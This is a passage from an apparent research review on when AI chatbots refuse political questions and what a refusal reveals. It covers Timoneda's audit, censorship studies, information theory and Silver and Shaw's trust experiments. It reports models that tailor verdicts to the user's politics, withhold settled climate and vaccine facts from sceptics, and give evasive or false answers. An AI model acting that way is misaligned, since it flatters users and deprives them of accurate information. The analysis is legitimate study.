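A system's behaviour on abortion doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on other topics. On Catalan independence, Claude declined 96% of the time with no difference between the two sides, whereas on abortion it had treated users unequally. DeepSeek became more willing to give verdicts, which averaged 1.7 for strong supporters of Spanish unity and 9.8 for strong supporters of independence. Grok gave a verdict in 56% of its answers to strong supporters of unity but only 5% of its answers to strong supporters of independence, and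 its verdicts favoured Spain whoever was asking.

How often a model refuses can depend heavily on the task. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures bias on international conflicts, found that the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 fully refused in just 0.7% of its responses, although the same model never gave Timoneda a verdict on abortion. *Poli-Bias* asks for analysis of hypothetical scenarios, and a model can analyse a conflict without saying who is right. The two studies also define refusal differently. For both reasons, neither figure is much use as a general refusal rate for Gemma.

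*Poli-Bias* also found models that treated two versions of the same scenario differently. Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fully refused one version but not the other in 18% of pairs. The figure for Gemma was zero.

Persistence can matter as much as topic. On Catalan independence, these are the shares of answers with a verdict at each stage:

| System | First question | First press | Second press |
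|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19% | 95% | 97% |
| Grok | 9% | 32% | 50% |
| Mistral | 1% | 13% | 61% |

Asking each question only once would have made all three models look reticent. DeepSeek usually gave its verdict after a single follow-up, so in practice it withheld that verdict mainly from users who didn't ask again. Gemma never gave a verdict on either contested topic, even when pressed.

The abortion conversations ended with a question about gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned. Grok was the only system whose answers followed the user's views on abortion. It answered free access to guns with a bare "Yes" in 16 of its 46 verdicts to strongly conservative users, and never gave that answer to liberal users. The average shift in its answers is less certain, because the judges scored one-word replies inconsistently and the shift isn't statistically significant when only Claude's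 scores are used. The test also made it unusually likely that a user's views on abortion would affect the answers on guns, because the user had just asked each system to guess their politics.

### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

Every system leaned towards the user's taste on pineapple pizza. Claude's opinions averaged 4.5 for users who hated pineapple and 8.2 for those who loved it. Gemma's opinions on the pizza shifted even more, though it gave no user a verdict on abortion. Mistral declined most often at the first question, 58% of the time, but only 18% of the time over all three turns.

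This is why Timoneda treats reticence on abortion as a policy rather than an inability. The pizza conversations used the same kind of script and also asked what "should" be the case, so a model that declined on abortion because it couldn't form or express a preference ought to have declined on pizza as well. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the non-answers either. Claude gave verdicts on abortion to some users, and GPT-5.5 gave them to nearly everyone, even though abortion is a harder question and a model able to joke about toppings could lack a settled view about the moral status of a fetus. The policy needn't be deliberate, since training on ratings can produce the same habit.

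On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral told everyone that warming is serious and caused mainly by humans. Their average scores for the most sceptical and the most convinced users differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The other two systems treated sceptics differently:

- Grok always gave a verdict, but a weaker one. It averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change and played down the danger, while roughly a quarter took the sceptic's side outright.
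- Gemma gave verdicts in line with the science, but only to 52% and 58% of the two groups of sceptics. Everyone else got one at least 96% of the time.

Gemma's non-answers on climate are harder to defend than those on abortion, because the evidence on climate is clear and the users who didn't get an answer were mostly those who didn't already accept it. The same thing happened in a smaller test on vaccine safety, where Gemma declined 47% of the time with strong sceptics and at most 5% with anyone else.

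The judges found only two non-answers among 2,608 responses about Nazism, both from Mistral. All six systems condemned Nazism, including when the user had said that history judges the Nazis too harshly.

### Why an average can mislead

Many evaluations give each system a single score for political lean. To do that, the researcher has to decide what to do with non-answers, and a common choice is to score them at the midpoint. This is reasonable if the question is what impression a reader takes from one balanced survey. Averaged over many users, however, it makes very different policies look the same. Suppose half the users are liberal and half conservative:

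| Policy | Score for liberal users | Score for conservative users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline for everyone | 5 (no verdict) | 5 (no verdict) | 5 |
| Give everyone the same compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agree with each user | 9 | 1 | 5 |

All three would be reported as centrist, although the last one never gives anybody a centrist answer.

Timoneda ran the abortion analysis with non-answers excluded and again with them scored at 5. When they were excluded, each step towards the liberal end of the user scale raised DeepSeek's score by 1.53 points. When they were scored at 5, the increase was only 0.36. Claude's figure fell from 0.30 to 0.02, which makes it look as if the user's politics had no effect. Scoring non-answers at 5 can also exaggerate the effect. On climate change, Gemma's figure rose from 0.20 to 0.69 because its many non-answers to sceptics were counted as middling verdicts.

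A midpoint score can also hide a change between versions of a product. Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. Scored this way, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which looks like a slight drift. But the people who got a verdict when they pressed for the second time had changed completely:

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 56% | 30% |
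| Moderately liberal | 68% | 30% |
| Undecided | 0% | 10% |
| Moderately conservative | 40% | 62% |
| Strongly conservative | 4% | 32% |

The verdicts had changed too. Strongly liberal users got an average of 9.2 from Grok 3 and 4.4 from Grok 4.3. The direction of the change fits xAI's stated aims, but Timoneda can't tell whether the company intended it or it was a side effect of other training. This comparison is less rigorous than the main audit because the Grok 3 conversations came from an archive and only one judge scored them. Nobody can repeat it, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

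### How much weight the audit can bear

The refusal rates are the strongest part of the audit. The two judge models are also among the systems tested, which could bias their judgments, but their separate results are close. Claude's refusal rate on abortion was 87% with GPT-5.5 as the only judge and 92% with Claude as the only judge.

The human check is weaker. Timoneda scored 700 answers from a pilot that used an earlier GPT model. The judges had excluded 555 of these as refusals or disputed cases. Timoneda placed 347 of the 555 exactly at the midpoint but saw a slight lean toward legal abortion in the other 208, more than a third of the replies that the judges had mostly treated as non-answers. On the 145 answers that the judges did score, their scores had a 0.74 correlation with Timoneda's. The pilot used only that one model, which never argued for restricting abortion, so the check provides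 little evidence about conservative verdicts or the other five systems.

Findings about how verdicts change with the user are less certain, because most systems gave so few verdicts. Claude gave 65 to users with a stated view on abortion, and 48 of those went to one group. The strongly conservative users who got a verdict may also differ from the few strongly liberal users who did, depending on how each conversation happened to go. To see how much the gap between the groups could vary, Timoneda discarded the surplus answers from the group that got more, first from one end of the scale and then from the other. For Claude, the gap ranged from −0.4 to 4.6 points, so its verdicts may change a great deal with the user or not at all. For DeepSeek, it stayed between 7.8 and 8.4, so its verdicts almost certainly do change. This method assumes that changing the user's politics in one direction only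 adds verdicts and never removes any. If Timoneda instead assumes the worst about every missing answer, the only shifts that remain are GPT-5.5's on abortion and GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's on Catalonia.

The conversations were all in English. Timoneda accessed the commercial models through their developer interfaces, so ChatGPT or the Claude app might behave differently. Newer models have replaced several of these versions, and the Grok comparison shows how much can change in five months, so the exact percentages are best read as a record of July 2026.

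### What the developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias by varying the question but not the person asking it. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives the model paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and compares how well it handles each. Both tests use a single message.

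These tests can catch a model that writes a better essay for one party than for the other, or one that takes on the slant of a loaded question, but not one that treats users differently after learning their politics over several messages. When a user who had revealed nothing asked about abortion, Claude declined the first question every time, which would look perfectly even-handed in a one-message test.

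Earlier studies have tested how models respond to different users. Timoneda cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel, who stated the user's political identity in the prompt and found that models leaned less liberal when the user was conservative. But these studies counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, which rarely happens, so they provide little evidence about which users get an answer.

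Timoneda suggests that developers publish figures with each release for a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one: the share of users who get a verdict, how much that share and the verdict itself each depend on users' politics, and what a refusal conveys. The scripts are public and a run costs little, so an outside group could produce the same figures.

### The language of the question

Chatbots can treat users differently based on the language they write in, even when users reveal nothing about their politics. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) compared chatbots' answers about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics in three languages. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, according to Timoneda's summary of the study. Google Search would often have given Russian speakers the information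 Bard withheld. The researchers also found that Bard's refusals generally matched leaked censorship guidelines from Yandex, the Russian technology company. A filter that avoids sensitive topics in Russian could produce much the same pattern by accident, so the match doesn't mean Google was following those guidelines. When the researchers later tested Gemini, it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

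Evidence conflicts on whether Russian systems refuse more often in Russian or in English. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked models about political figures and found that YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often in Russian. They suggest that the developers tailored the restrictions to a domestic audience. But a researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent reports that Alice, Yandex's assistant, refused 86% of questions about the war in Ukraine when asked in English, and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

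The questions and the products differ, so both findings could be right. The Kyiv Independent audit was also small, covering seven facts about the war, and its 86% corresponds to six of them. Still, a low refusal rate can be bad for users, because the Russian speakers who got answers from Alice mostly got false ones.

### The country where a model was made

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events and topics the Chinese government is known to censor, and some milder ones, and asked each question up to 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

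Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more because of their training data rather than government rules by asking the same questions in English. If Chinese-language data were the whole explanation, most of the gap between Chinese and American models should have disappeared. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more likely to refuse on every topic. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These findings point towards regulation, but the study is observational, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

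Pan and Xu's count of refusals is also narrow, because it covers short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I am unable" and leaves out longer evasions. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, without mentioning the Great Firewall. Another identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. Users can at least recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice that an answer is evasive or false.

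Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a design closer to Timoneda's. They gave ten models political requests that differed only in setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. This is better evidence of a political restriction than a high overall refusal rate, because general caution alone would be unlikely to vary with the country named. The researchers also found that the overall gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models depends on which models they include, so Pan and Xu's percentages might differ with another selection.

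The restrictions cover organising as well as criticism of the government. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused requests to help organise people more often than requests that expressed an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could bring people together more often than posts that attacked officials. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising.

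Some models from outside China and Russia also avoid domestic politics. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. They also found that Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the refusals they counted were only statements that the model had no information about the person. Google's reasons may also be quite different from those of a company bound by Chinese rules.

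## How much information a non-answer carries

A user who asks whether abortion should be legal often learns less from a refusal than from a reasoned answer, but this depends on what the user wants to know. A reply can carry information about the truth of the matter, the model's own leaning, and the arguments. A refusal can even reveal the model's verdict, if the model refuses more often when that verdict is "no" than when it is "yes".

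### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty a person has about a question, in units called bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or of any question with two equally likely answers. The entropy is lower when one answer is more likely, because the person could already make a decent guess. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the formula is:

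H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 bits at 80%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 at certainty.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a reply lowers the listener's entropy about a particular question. The same reply can therefore carry a lot of information about the model's verdict and none about the truth. The amount also depends on what the listener already knew. It doesn't measure importance, so a bit about pizza toppings counts the same as a bit about a medical diagnosis.

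### What a refusal reveals about the verdict

Suppose a user asks a model yes-or-no questions and thinks each verdict equally likely. "Verdict" here means the answer the model would give if it had to, since a model that declines may have no settled view beyond that. When the model does answer, it states its verdict truthfully.

A model that always answers reveals 1 bit about its verdict. A model that always declines reveals 0, because the user gets the same reply either way. Now suppose that the model declines 80% of the time when its verdict is "no" and 20% of the time when it is "yes", perhaps because the people who rated its replies in training objected more to one verdict than the other. Over 100 questions, the replies would come out like this:

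| Model's verdict | Declines | States the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Yes | 10 | 40 | 50 |

In 40 of the 50 refusals, the withheld verdict is "no". After a refusal, a user who knows these rates should therefore move from 50% to 80% confidence that the verdict is "no", which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. An answer leaves none. Since half the replies are refusals, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, so the user learns about 0.64 of the original 1 bit per reply.

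Most of this information comes from the answers. A model that declined half the time at random would reveal 0.5 bits, so the uneven refusals add about 0.14 bits, and they add more as the two refusal rates move apart. If the model declined whenever its verdict was "no" and answered whenever it was "yes", it would reveal the full 1 bit, as much as a model that always answers.

For any single refusal, what counts is the ratio of the two rates. Here it is 80 to 20, so the odds on "no" go from 1:1 to 4:1. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) derives a similar ratio for a forecaster whose peer sometimes stays silent. In one case it considers, the peer never reveals a disagreement and reveals an agreement with probability α. If the peer's own reports are right with probability q, silence is this many times as likely when the forecaster is right as when the forecaster is wrong:

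(1 − qα) / (1 − (1 − q)α)

If the peer never speaks, the ratio is 1 and silence carries no information. If the peer is right 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.67 when they voice half of their agreements and to 0.25 when they voice all of them. A peer who never criticises but praises often enough can therefore still communicate criticism by staying silent. The same is true of an assistant that agrees with users when it can and declines otherwise.

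All these figures are for a user who knows the refusal rates, and a user who sees only one conversation doesn't know them. Timoneda found that some deployed systems refuse selectively, based on the user's politics. If a system refuses liberals more often than conservatives, but its refusal rate within each group doesn't depend on the verdict it would give, a liberal can't infer anything about the verdict from a refusal.

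### What a refusal reveals about the truth

If the model's verdicts are right 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the user's confidence in "yes" from 50% to 90%. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so an answer gives about 0.53 bits of information about the truth. A model that always refuses gives none. The model with uneven refusals gives about 0.35 bits on average, because a refusal raises the user's confidence in "no" only to 74%.

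These figures apply only to questions with a true answer that someone could use to score the model, such as whether humans are warming the climate. The question of whether abortion should be legal may not have a true answer, and even people who think it does can't agree on how to check the model's record. On questions like that, nobody can say how much truth a refusal withholds.

On factual questions, a model can sometimes convey more about the truth by declining than by answering. Suppose it is right 96% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 66% of the time on the rest, or 90% overall. If it answers everything in the same confident tone, the user gets an average of 0.53 bits of information per question. If it declines the less reliable fifth and the user knows why, the average rises to 0.61 bits because the remaining answers are more reliable. Answering that fifth with an accurate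 warning about its lower reliability would raise the average slightly further, to 0.62 bits. Users may not notice the benefit of declining, since there is evidence that people don't rate the other answers as more accurate when a system refuses some questions.

For *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers gave models questions with "Unknown" as an option, then removed that option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models then averaged about 66% correct, where guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers conclude that the models were biased towards abstaining and could have answered. That is fair, but the models had withheld little information, since a verdict between two equally likely answers that is right 66% of the time provides only about 0.08 bits.

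The same models explained their abstentions poorly. When asked whether they had abstained because they weren't capable of answering or because the question had no answer, they gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases. An explained refusal seems to carry more information than an unexplained one, but the explanation may be wrong.

### When silence reveals everything

Economists have a more radical argument about silence, known as unravelling. Imagine sellers whose goods are graded from 1 to 5 for quality, with each grade equally common. Every seller knows their goods' grade and can prove it to buyers at no cost.

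1. If no seller reveals a grade, buyers assume the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 lose by this, so they reveal their grades.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and assume the new average of 2. Sellers with a 3 therefore reveal theirs.
3. The average among silent sellers drops to 1.5, so those with a 2 speak up as well.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers treat anyone who is silent as a 1.

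Buyers then learn exactly as much from silence as from disclosure. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result is that a sender who can prove any true claim reveals all the evidence.

The argument needs several assumptions, and an AI model asked about abortion fails most of them:

- **The buyers know that the seller has the information.** If some sellers never learned their grade and can't prove it, a seller with a bad grade can pass as one of them, and unravelling stops. A user can't tell whether a model has a verdict to reveal.
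- **The seller can prove the grade.** A model can state a leaning, but the user has only its word for it.
- **Disclosure is free.** For a developer, a verdict on abortion may bring bad publicity.
- **Everyone agrees on what counts as good news.** All buyers prefer a 5 to a 1. A supporter of abortion rights who reads silence as bad news will conclude that the model opposes abortion, and an opponent will conclude from the same words that it supports it.
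- **The buyers notice the silence and reason it through.**

In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), only the sender knows what disclosure would cost, or whether it would bring a benefit. Silence might then mean only that disclosure was too costly at the time. The paper also shows that uncertainty about the cost can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically, so silence doesn't necessarily signal the worst news. A developer's costs are hard to see from outside and vary by country and topic, which makes its model's silence harder to interpret.

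Unravelling works better for arguments than for leanings, because a user can check an argument. Suppose a model claims that a policy reduces crime and the user asks for its evidence. If good evidence existed, the user would expect the model to give it, so a vague reply suggests that the evidence is weak.

Even in a laboratory, people don't draw the full inference from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to disclose private information to receivers in a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The argument predicts that receivers would assume the worst of a silent sender, so senders would gain nothing by withholding. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough. When the researchers asked players what they believed, they found that receivers acted largely in line with their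 beliefs, so much of the error came from the beliefs themselves. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers had no repeated feedback. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, because a model that declines doesn't usually reveal its verdict afterwards. This suggests users would extract less than 0.64 bits from the selective model even if its refusal rates were public. However, the result is weak evidence about how people read a political refusal, because politics lacks the game's clear good and bad direction.

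### Neither confirm nor deny

A government agency's refusal can also reveal information. An agency that withholds a record under the US Freedom of Information Act ordinarily searches for it first, then cites the exemption that allows the refusal. This confirms that the record exists (Office of Government Information Services, 2024). If the record's existence is itself sensitive, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny it. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after Howard Hughes's submarine retrieval ship, the Glomar Explorer. In a case decided in 1976, the CIA had refused to confirm or deny its ties to the ship.

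Agencies later used the same reply to protect privacy, since merely appearing in police files carries a stigma. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) explains why they have to use it consistently. Suppose an agency replies "no records" to requests about nine people, then refuses to confirm or deny that it has records on a tenth. The refusal discloses that the tenth person has a file. If one person in ten has a file, the requester starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that person, and the refusal removes all of it. If the agency gives every requester the same refusal, the requester still thinks there is a 10% chance that the person has a file.

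A model's refusal hides its leaning only if the model would have declined whatever its verdict, not just when the verdict would embarrass someone.

Computer scientists found the same problem in databases. Suppose a database reports that three employees earn $150,000 between them, and someone then asks for the highest salary. If the highest is $50,000, all three must earn that amount, so the answer would reveal all three salaries. If it is higher, the answer doesn't reveal what any one employee earns. A program that refuses to answer only when the true answer would reveal someone's salary will refuse here only if the highest is $50,000, so the refusal also reveals all three salaries. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, describes a remedy called simulatable auditing. The program decides whether to refuse by looking only at the questions and answers so far,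 which the person asking has already seen, so the refusal can't depend on the hidden data.

This distinction matters for the filters that developers put around a model. A classifier that blocks every question about abortion before it reaches the model can't reveal the model's verdict, because the model hasn't produced one. A filter that reads the model's drafts and blocks those that look controversial might show the user an identical refusal, but it can reveal the verdict if it blocks drafts that say "no" more often than drafts that say "yes".

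US agencies have taken different approaches to searching for records before they give a Glomar response. The Office of Government Information Services says they ordinarily don't search, which keeps the reply independent of the files. In 1986, the Department of Justice told agencies to search and review the records first in privacy cases, because some records don't deserve protection. For example, the person may have died or given consent, or the government may already have announced the investigation. The department also saw a strong public interest in disclosing formal findings of misconduct by senior officials.

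That last exception could reveal a little. If an agency always releases such findings, a refusal about a senior official suggests that there are none. A model that declines to take positions, with some exceptions, reveals information in a similar way. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who gets a condemnation of slavery and a survey of views on euthanasia learns that OpenAI considers euthanasia an open question, but not which side the model favours.

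A uniform policy also withholds answers from people who could safely have had them. When the Department of Justice explained why Congress created a separate mechanism for three narrow categories of records, it noted that "neither confirm nor deny" would have to cover a wide range of requests to be effective, which would greatly limit access to information. Google's restriction on Gemini's election answers also withheld some answers that would have been safe to give.

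### A bare verdict and a balanced survey

The worked example leaves out the arguments, which are often what a user most needs. Suppose a user is unsure about six independent points in the abortion debate, such as whether most opponents would allow an exception to save the woman's life, and thinks each is as likely to be true as false. A balanced survey that settles all six provides 6 bits about the debate, while a bare "yes" provides none. If the user already knew all six, the "yes" would be the only new information in a reply.

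A user who doesn't know whether the model's judgement is any good also can't learn much about the right answer from a "yes", but can still examine an argument and decide that it is weak.

A survey of the arguments reveals nothing about the model's leaning if the model would have written the same survey with the opposite leaning. This is harder to guarantee for a survey than for a one-line refusal, because the model has to choose which side to put first, how many arguments to give each, and whether to write "fetus" or "unborn child". If those choices vary with its leaning, a careful reader can partly infer the leaning from them.

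There seems to be no direct test of this with political surveys, and the closest experiment uses secret words. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a word such as "violin", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to say which story went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time.

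The secret word never appeared in a story, but it affected what the models wrote about. One model with the word "lighthouse" described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For five of the seven models, the reader picked the right story 64% to 79% of the time. At 79%, the reader is in about the same position as a user who is 80% sure of the verdict after the model with uneven refusals declines to give it. Claude Opus 4.6 could also use another model's clues, matching DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time.

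Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word led readers to choose the wrong story more often than chance for six of the seven models. With "patience", for example, one model wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. Readers of GPT-5.4's stories were right only 8.8% of the time. Anyone who knew to reverse their answers would be right about 91% of the time, so the stories still carried information about the word. A model that tries hard to avoid sounding liberal might reveal a liberal leaning in the same way, although nobody tested that here.

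How much leaked depended on the form of the writing:

| Writer | Stories | Five-paragraph essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 50% | 50% |

Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. A stock refusal should also leak nothing, since its wording is the same whatever the model would have said. The essays leaked less than the stories but were nearly as long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's rigid structure gave the word less room to influence the text, and most balanced surveys have a rigid structure too.

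That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is loose. The models in this experiment could choose any subject, and in Llama's essays the secret seems to have leaked through that choice. A model surveying the abortion debate can't choose its subject, which removes one source of leakage. However, its leaning is about the topic it is describing, and that leaning comes from training, whereas the secret words came from a prompt.

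The survey is also only one message, so it can't hide a leaning that the model showed in earlier replies. All six systems that Timoneda tested on abortion showed a leaning at some point.

### When declining conveys less

The table shows how much information different replies carry under the assumptions of the worked example: two equally likely verdicts, a model that is right 90% of the time, and a user who knows how the model behaves. The word "always" matters because the figures describe a policy, not a single reply.

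| What the model always does | About the truth | About its verdict | About the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a bare verdict | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | None |
| States a verdict with reasons | 0.53 bits or more | 1 bit | At least one side |
| Repeats the user's own view | 0 | 0 | None |
| Gives a flat refusal | 0 | 0 | None |
| Declines 80% of "no" verdicts and 20% of "yes" verdicts | 0.35 bits | 0.64 bits | None |
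| Gives a balanced survey | Depends on what the user makes of it | 0, if the wording doesn't vary with the verdict | Both sides |

A uniform flat refusal conveys less about everything in the table than a reasoned answer from a model that would say the same to anyone. A balanced survey conveys less about the verdict than the reasoned answer does, and probably less about the truth where the model is reliable, but it can easily convey more about the arguments if the reasoned answer covers only one side. A reasoned answer that includes the whole survey and adds a verdict contains at least as much information as the survey alone.

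The claim fails most clearly when an assistant always mirrors the user's view. The user could have predicted the reply, so a confident "yes" carries no more information than a refusal. A user who doesn't realise this may take the reply as independent support and end up more misled than one who got no answer. Real systems are less extreme. GPT-5.5's verdicts on abortion, for example, moved only part of the way towards conservative users. Still, the more a verdict depends on who is asking, the less a user loses when the model withholds it.

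## Why people read a non-answer as concealment

A non-answer can lead listeners to guess at a speaker's view even when it carries no information about that view. If they infer that the speaker is hiding a view, the inference is called attributed concealment. It can reduce trust in the speaker more than open disagreement would.

Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements*, give the example of a new employee in an office where most people want stricter gun laws. She says she doesn't want to express an opinion about gun control. Her colleagues might reason like this:

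1. She chose not to answer, so she must have a reason.
2. If she agreed with us, she could have said so honestly and we would have liked her for it. Silence makes more sense if she disagrees.
3. She probably opposes stricter gun laws.
4. She is hiding her view to manage what we think of her, so we should trust her less.

This resembles the argument about sellers who don't reveal their grades, but here the listeners also judge the speaker's character. They may be wrong, because an employee who is undecided or dislikes political talk at work could get the same reaction.

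### How the audience changes the guess

Silver and Shaw tested this reasoning in 11 experiments with 4,383 participants, most of whom took part online. In Experiment 1a, 301 people each read one of three stories, in which a judge was asked about abortion, a businessman about football players who kneel during the national anthem, or a state representative about Confederate statues. Every speaker called the issue complex and declined to take a side. The versions of each story differed only in whether the audience was mostly liberal or mostly conservative.

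Participants then guessed the speaker's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). Their guesses averaged +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative. In all three stories, participants on average took the same refusal as a sign that the speaker's politics were opposite to the audience's. A second experiment, about an English professor at a department meeting and a cousin at a family barbecue, gave similar results.

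Real footage produced smaller differences. When participants watched the owner of the Kansas City Chiefs avoid a question about the anthem, their guesses averaged +0.24 when the audience was liberal and −0.04 when it was conservative, a difference just short of statistical significance. Silver and Shaw suggest that participants may have already assumed that wealthy team owners lean conservative. Listeners seem to combine a speaker's non-answer with what they already believe about people like that speaker.

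### Trust compared with open disagreement

In Experiment 3, a businessman considering a run for office either declined to take a side on the anthem or openly disagreed with his audience. Participants thought he disagreed less strongly when he declined, yet they trusted him less. This was true even of participants who shared the audience's view and so disagreed with him when he spoke up.

Silver and Shaw found the same gap in other settings. These are average trust ratings out of 7. The figures for the businessman cover only participants who shared his audience's view.

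| Speaker | Declines to take a side | Openly disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Businessman considering a run for office | 3.25 | 5.01 |
| Businesswoman running for office | 3.04 | 5.21 |
| Anonymous partner in a game | 4.20 | 5.07 |
| One of two possible partners in a game | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| New acquaintance among friends | 4.46 | 5.29 |

The gap is widest for the two would-be politicians, who have the most to gain from hiding an unpopular view. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that incentives matter.

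The two games, both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, tested whether lower trust changes what people do when money is involved. In this kind of game, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. Participants first stated a view on gun ownership, then learned whether their partner had agreed, disagreed or declined to take a side.

In the first game, 90.1% of participants cooperated with a partner who agreed with them, 72.7% with one who disagreed and 70.5% with one who declined to take a position. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show that declining reduced cooperation more than disagreeing did. In the second game, participants had to choose between a partner who disagreed with them and one who had declined, and 61.2% chose the one who disagreed.

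People don't seem to expect this penalty. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine that they were up for a promotion, needed their coworkers' trust and disagreed with them on a political issue. Of these, 62.8% said they would try to stay out of the issue if it came up. About three-quarters of the whole group thought a short statement would build more trust than an explanation of why they were staying out.

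### Whether giving a reason helps

Experiment 5 directly tested the effect of giving a reason for not taking sides. Participants imagined a new acquaintance joining a group of friends who mostly shared the participant's view on gun control. The acquaintance either disagreed or said, "I'd really rather not take sides on that issue right now", sometimes adding a reason. Participants guessed how far the acquaintance opposed their own view, from −3 to +3, and rated the acquaintance's trustworthiness and knowledge of the issue out of 7.

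| What the acquaintance does | Guessed opposition | Trust | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees openly | 1.52 | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declines without a reason | 0.81 | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Declines and says they avoid politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declines and says both sides have good arguments | 0.27 | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declines and says they don't know enough | 0.23 | 5.04 | 2.79 |

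None of the reasons for declining to take a position earned the acquaintance more trust than openly disagreeing. Claiming ignorance came closest, and the difference in trust could be due to chance, but it made the acquaintance look much less knowledgeable. Saying that both sides had merit was the best compromise, since it recovered much of the lost trust and made the acquaintance look better informed than someone who disagreed. Citing a general rule against discussing politics did little to change what people thought the acquaintance believed.

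These reasons have rough counterparts in AI replies. A bare "I'd rather not take sides" corresponds to a flat refusal, citing a rule about politics to an explained refusal that cites policy, and pleading ignorance to a claim of incapacity. The sentence about both sides resembles a balanced survey but is much shorter. Silver and Shaw think a fuller discussion of a moderate position might reduce the penalty further, but they note the irony that a speaker who has to explain so much isn't really free to stay out of the argument.

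### When silence doesn't look strategic

If people distrust silence because it looks strategic, they should distrust it less when the speaker has nothing to gain. In Experiment 6a, a county judge told an interviewer that he wasn't sure what he thought about gun control and should be considered neutral. Participants rated their trust in him at 3.19 out of 7 when he was about to seek re-election and 3.86 when he was about to retire. They guessed that the judge seeking re-election leaned against their own view, but didn't guess this about the retiring judge.

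Experiment 6b gave participants a reason to believe the silence was sincere. A businesswoman running for office declined to take a side on border security. Some participants also read that she later told her husband privately that she had always been neutral on the issue. With this detail, trust in her rose from 3.04 to 5.02, about the same as when she openly disagreed (5.21), and more participants were inclined to vote for her than in either of the other versions.

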